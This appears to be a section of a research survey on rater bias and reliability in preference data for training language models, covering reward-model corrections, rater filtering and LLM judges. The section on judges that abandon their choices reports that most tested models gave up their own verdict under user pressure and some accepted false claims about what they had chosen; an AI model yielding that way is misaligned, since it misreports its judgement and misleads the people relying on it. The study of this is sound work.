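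The original model also treats all items as equally hard. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version for paired comparisons in which a rater's reliability, $\theta_j$, multiplies the gap in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_j(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_j (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A rater with $\theta_j = 1$ follows the ordinary model, and one with $\theta_j = 0$ chooses at random. A rater with $\theta_j = 0.5$ picks the better response 73% of the time instead of 88% when the reward gap is 2, and 55% instead of 60% when the gap is 0.4. All raters still share one reward $r$, so a bias they have in common ends up in $r$ as before.

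Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested whether modeling rater reliability improves training. They fitted the Dawid-Skene model to two public preference datasets, dropped the pairs it classified as ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two older open models, with three methods that learn directly from preferences. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, rose in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and method, with a median gain of 2.4 percentage points.

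It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from knowing which raters were reliable. The method raised the share of pairs treated as ties from about 12% to about 30% in both datasets, so it also removed many close calls. One dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. Yet the largest gain, from 28.6% to 40.3%, came from that dataset, with a training method that had otherwise made the model worse. Dropping close calls may explain much of the improvement. In the other dataset, the raters who seemed least reliable had mostly labelled very few pairs, so excluding them would have penalized them for labelling little.

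### Adjusting for severity, length and style

A developer who derives preferences from scores can first use the many-facet Rasch model, described earlier, to adjust for each rater's severity, as long as the raters have scored some of the same responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per response as an example of a suitable design, and suggest following up on raters in the most extreme 2.5% at either end. This rule flags about 5% of raters even when all of them are good, so a flag justifies reviewing a rater's work but not deleting it.

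Leaderboards use regression to adjust for style. Arena's style control, like Scale AI's adjustments, adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the model that wrote the response, $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words, and $\gamma$ is how much an extra hundred words adds to a response's score. The regression can estimate $\gamma$ because the same model writes longer answers on some occasions than on others.

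Suppose a model wins 65% of its comparisons with answers that are 300 words longer than its rival's, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Removing the effect of length lowers its win rate to 58%. But if half of the benefit of length came from useful detail, the fair figure would be about 61%. The regression can't separate useful detail from raters' bias toward length, so anyone who publishes the adjusted ranking is assuming that none of the benefit came from quality.

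Ferrara and colleagues apply a similar correction during training. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a bias parameter for a chosen feature. The parameter accounts for some of the raters' preference for the feature, so the language model learns less of that preference.

They first tested this with 60 simulated raters who had known biases towards the names signed under responses. Before training, two language models used names associated with women about half the time. After ordinary DPO, this rose to 96% to 97%. Across two models and two kinds of name, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

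They then used 30,847 judgments from 227 real raters to compare their method with two earlier corrections for length, R-DPO and SamPO. The table shows the average length of the trained models' answers in tokens (words or pieces of words). It also shows how much more accurately each model predicted raters' choices when the two responses clearly differed in length than for other pairs. A large positive gap suggests the model has learned to favour longer responses, and a negative gap suggests the opposite.

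| Training method | Length, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Length, 8-billion-parameter model | Prediction gap (points), smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 289 | 310 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 378 | 12.6 and 9.5 |
| BA-DPO with one shared bias parameter | 341 | 344 | 1.9 and 3.4 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 | -4.0 and -3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 8.8 and 6.1 |

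R-DPO reduced length the most but seems to have overcorrected, since the trained models then favoured shorter answers. At its published strength, it cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens while raising the share with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, from 58% before training to 70%.

BA-DPO did better on this test, but it still has the identification problem. Its default target is to keep the feature as common as it was before training, which is a choice and not a finding about quality. About half of the extra length remained, and we can't tell from the labels whether it was useful. A prediction gap near zero isn't proof of success either, because pairs of different length may be easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

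Knowing who gave each label added little. In the simulation, a version of the method that estimated each rater's bias separately recovered those biases almost perfectly (correlations of 0.95 to 0.98), but it produced nearly the same language model as a version with one bias parameter shared by all raters. The language model doesn't receive the rater's identity as an input, so only the bias that raters have in common can affect its answers.

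*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a correction that uses the developer's judgment. The reward model scores responses on a list of named behaviours, and the labels determine how much each behaviour counts. The developer can prevent the reward model from rewarding undesirable behaviours on the list, such as sycophancy, even if raters liked them. A bias towards anything not on the list is also harder for the model to learn.

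### Training losses that allow for wrong labels

Noise-robust losses allow for some labels being wrong without identifying which. A developer who knows what fraction of labels flip at random can apply the random-flip formula given earlier to the reward model's predictions before comparing them with the labels. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of labels shrank a gap of 1 to 0.57, and this correction recovers the full gap.

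The same correction increases a bias that all raters share. Suppose A and B are equally good, no labels flip, and all raters have a bias of 0.4 towards B. A wins 40% of the labels. A developer who wrongly assumes that 20% of the labels flipped at random will conclude that careful raters would have chosen A only 34% of the time. The corrected reward model learns a gap of 0.68 in favour of B, which is larger than the raters' bias. If 20% of the labels really had flipped, the flips would have weakened the bias in the data, and the correction would restore it to 0.4.

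More elaborate losses let the error rate vary from pair to pair, but Wu points out that they still assume the pattern of errors is identifiable. They are better suited to correcting careless clicks than a taste that most raters share.

### Filtering out raters and minority views

Many projects remove raters who look unreliable, but a careful person with an unusual opinion can look much like someone who isn't trying. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 questions about their experience of the work.

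On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the safety ratings, two of the three filters did slightly better than that rule, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Once about 5% of raters had been removed, removing more moved the average label further from the genuine raters' average. The filters often kept spammers and removed people who disagreed with the majority.

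The filters failed because they flag erratic answers, while the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. If most people call most conversations safe, someone who clicks "safe" without reading will agree with the majority more often than a careful rater who sees problems that others miss.

Removing a real minority also exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer warm career advice and 30 prefer blunt advice. A reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of warmth. If a filter drops 25 of the 30 as outliers, the gap grows to 2.64. Giving the 30 less weight has the same effect, but milder.

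*ARTICLE* (2024) suggests judging raters by whether their own answers are consistent. In tests on two datasets of offensive speech, this method kept consistent raters with unusual views. It is a better test for questions of taste, but a rater who always clicks "safe" is also perfectly consistent, so a developer would still need attention checks.

The inconsistency filter for harm ratings, described earlier, had the related problem of mostly removing lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves reward models. Huang and colleagues got encouraging results, but they trained language models directly and did not test a reward model.

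### Language models as raters

LLM judges have rater effects of their own, even though they aren't subject to fatigue or concern about future contracts. The most thorough audit so far is Sunkavalli's study of essay marking. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data but publicly registered the plan only afterwards, so outsiders can't confirm its date. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays.

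On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the difference in severity. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but no more accurate.

Severity also changed when companies updated their models.

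| Older and newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | -133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | -19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 |

Such changes cancel in paired comparisons, as they do with human raters, but a developer who compares this month's scores with last month's could mistake an update to the judge for a change in quality. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would detect four of these five changes at least 86% of the time. Adjusting each model with 100 human-scored essays reduced its typical error from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error came mostly from disagreement about which essays were better, which adjusting for severity cannot fix.

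Sunkavalli's audit left open whether models show more halo than people. In the planned comparison, models' scores on different criteria moved together more than those of trained human raters (an average leftover correlation of 0.26, against 0.15), but the models and the people had marked different essays with different criteria. After seeing this result, Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays. The result reversed, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo among six cheaper models.

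The audited models are no longer current. The newest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, came before Claude Opus 5, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of an English language arts assessment, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity, so large differences in severity aren't inevitable.

More capable models may also come closer to people on some tasks. In the hate-speech study described earlier, Sachdeva and Boudol found that, across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful (correlation of 0.52), which put them closer to the typical human rater. In the essay audit, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were further from the human scores than Sonnet 4.5's.

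Task design affects models' labels at least as much as people's. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under 12 reasonable task designs. Repeating the same design gave very similar labels (median kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but changing the design lowered agreement to 0.76. Depending on the model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%.

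Reiter and colleagues compared this with the earlier experiment in which people labelled the same tweets under five layouts. The standard deviation of the share across designs was about 5.6 percentage points for the models and about 3 points for people. This doesn't prove that models are more sensitive to design, because the two sets of designs were different. It does show that a judge's labels can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend on an arbitrary choice of format.

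### Judges that abandon their choices

Wu's choice-blindness study also tested fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses from Anthropic's dataset and explained its choice. A follow-up message then either told the model, falsely and without pressure, that it had chosen the other response, or correctly stated its choice and pressed it to change.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Pressure was far more effective. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model gave up its own choice in 91% of cases.

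Some models seem to have caught the false statement only because their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, perhaps by comparing the responses again. Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their first preference was weak.

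Most judging systems record the judge's first verdict without challenging it, so the result matters more for systems in which several judges debate or a person can dispute a verdict. It also suggests that a prompt hinting at the developer's preferred answer could act as a strong demand cue, although Wu did not test that. The models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and many were small or cheap, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It is unknown how often today's leading models would give way.

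### Whether judges inherit human bias

A judge trained only on human preference labels should inherit any bias the raters share, because it can't separate that bias from quality using the labels alone. Ferrara and colleagues' simulation is good evidence of this. The language models barely showed the planted bias towards certain names before training, but picked it up during training.

General-purpose LLM judges are harder to assess because companies train them on many kinds of data and publish few details. As earlier sections described, both people and LLM judges tend to favour longer responses. The judges may have inherited this preference from human raters, but they could also have learned it from other text, or the longer responses could be better.

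A model judge may have inherited its raters' tastes even if it scores more harshly or leniently than people do. Broukhim and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored written responses about 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the people who had originally rated them in PRISM, while a new group of human readers differed from the original raters by less than a point. But paired comparisons contain no information about the overall level of scores, so a judge could learn all of its raters' tastes from them and still give much higher scores than those raters would.

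Cases in which people and models prefer different responses are stronger evidence against simple copying. For example, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested mostly disagreed with people about jargon and vagueness. But those models had learned from different raters than the people they were compared with, so the disagreement doesn't show what they inherited. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on labels with opposite planted biases, along with the usual mix of other data, and then use each copy as a judge. If the copies' verdicts differed in the direction of the planted biases, the labels would be the cause.

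Developers can correct a judge model with a small sample of human labels, but this makes its results more like people's, biases included. Suppose a judge prefers the warm response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 400 of these pairs, the judge prefers the warm response in 70% and people prefer it in 60%. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 60% for the full set. If the responses were equally good and the people shared a bias towards warmth, the correct figure would be 50%, and the correction would have replaced the judge's bias with theirs. *ABC-Align* (2026) develops a correction for biased labelling models and includes a simulation in which the model's labels have a systematic bias but the human labels contain only random noise. A developer using real raters would first have to establish that their labels have no systematic bias.
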